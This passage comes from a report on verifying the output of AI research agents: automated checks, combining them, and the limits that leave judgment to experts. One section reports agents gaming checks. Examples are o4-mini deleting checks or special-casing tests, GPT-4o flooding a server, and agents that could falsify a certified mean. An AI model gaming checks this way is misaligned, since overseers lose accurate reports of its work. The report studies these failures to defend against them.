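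This arrangement suits tasks with known answers. In a physics simulation, the agent's own code often produces the data, and there is no hidden list of answers. Someone has to read or independently rewrite the simulation to check it.

### Agents that learn to pass the checks

If developers train or select agents by a checker's verdicts, the agents may learn to satisfy the checker without reporting more accurately. There is good evidence that agents do this with other automatic tests. CAISI found five tasks that o4-mini passed by removing existing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. In a test of hacking skills, several models produced the required effect on a server without exploiting the intended weakness. GPT-4o, for example, took the server offline by flooding it with random data. According to CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that learned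 in training to pass tests without doing the work.

CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Its search tool could have missed cases, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence of how often newer agents cheat.

Checks of research papers create similar incentives. Eigner and colleagues warn that when success depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof, the model keeps revising its translation until it compiles, even if the meaning changes. An agent could also exploit the number-tracing program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, getting the false mean of 82.0% certified by not saving the true mean.

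Combining checks that use different evidence makes it harder for a false number to pass. A script that recalculates the mean from the individual runs would reject the reported 82.0%. To pass both checks, the agent would also have to alter the run records, but a rerun would still produce the original accuracies. To pass the rerun as well, the agent would have to change the code, and the code might then no longer match the method section.

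How much protection multiple checks give depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of faults. If the misses are independent, only 0.8% of faults get past all three. But if half of each check's misses are faults that none of the three can detect, about 10% get through. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that the independence of different tools is an assumption, and that even separately developed programs tend to fail on the same cases.

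Existing results support combining checks to catch ordinary errors. Re-execution caught most of the false values that Dong had written consistently into every file, while tracing caught none. Reading the code exposed repositories that reproduced their figures with a different method. But the DeepScientist solution with the scrambled columns passed both the score check and the check on task rules. None of these studies trained an agent to defeat several checks at once, so we don't know how well a combination would work against such an agent. Developers can at least keep some checks out of training and use them only for auditing.

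### Failures that need a domain expert

Judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion often takes an expert, while a programmer can find a constant in a script or a duplicated test item without knowing the field. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, all of ScientistOne's testable scores were reproducible, but an AI reviewer accepted only 6 of its 15 papers. Across all five systems in the audit, the reviewer rated clarity highest and soundness lowest. Its most common criticisms were missing comparisons with published methods and tests that measured a proxy instead of the whole system's performance. An AI reviewer is a weak substitute for an expert, but a paper can have these faults even when its numbers are correct.

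Human experts have reached harsher verdicts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. It describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished conference papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents had six days and that the papers' human authors then reviewed the results.

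The expert reviewers gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agents' own AI reviews raised many of the same problems but were milder, with mostly "weak reject" verdicts. Two papers are a small sample, and the expert reviewers were well informed but not neutral, because they had written the human papers on the same questions.

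The table gives examples of what a program can settle and what it leaves to an expert.

| Possible failure | What a program can confirm | What an expert must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous claim | Each reading is true or false | Which reading the paper should assert |
| Unsuitable measure | The accuracy is correct | Whether accuracy matters here, since a model that never detects a rare disease can still score 95% |
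| Weak comparison | The method beats the listed baselines | Whether the list includes the best existing method, properly tuned |
| Hidden leak | No test item occurs in the training data | Whether an input gives away the answer, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis |
| Wrong analysis | Two statistics packages give the same p-value | Whether the test suits the data and the question |
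| Unsupported explanation | The predicted pattern occurs | Whether another cause would produce the same pattern |

Experts cannot read everything that agents produce. Eigner and colleagues suggest sending them the claims that can be read in more than one way, that tools disagree on, or that seriously conflict with the artefact. This saves time, but experts will not see a claim that every tool misread in the same way.
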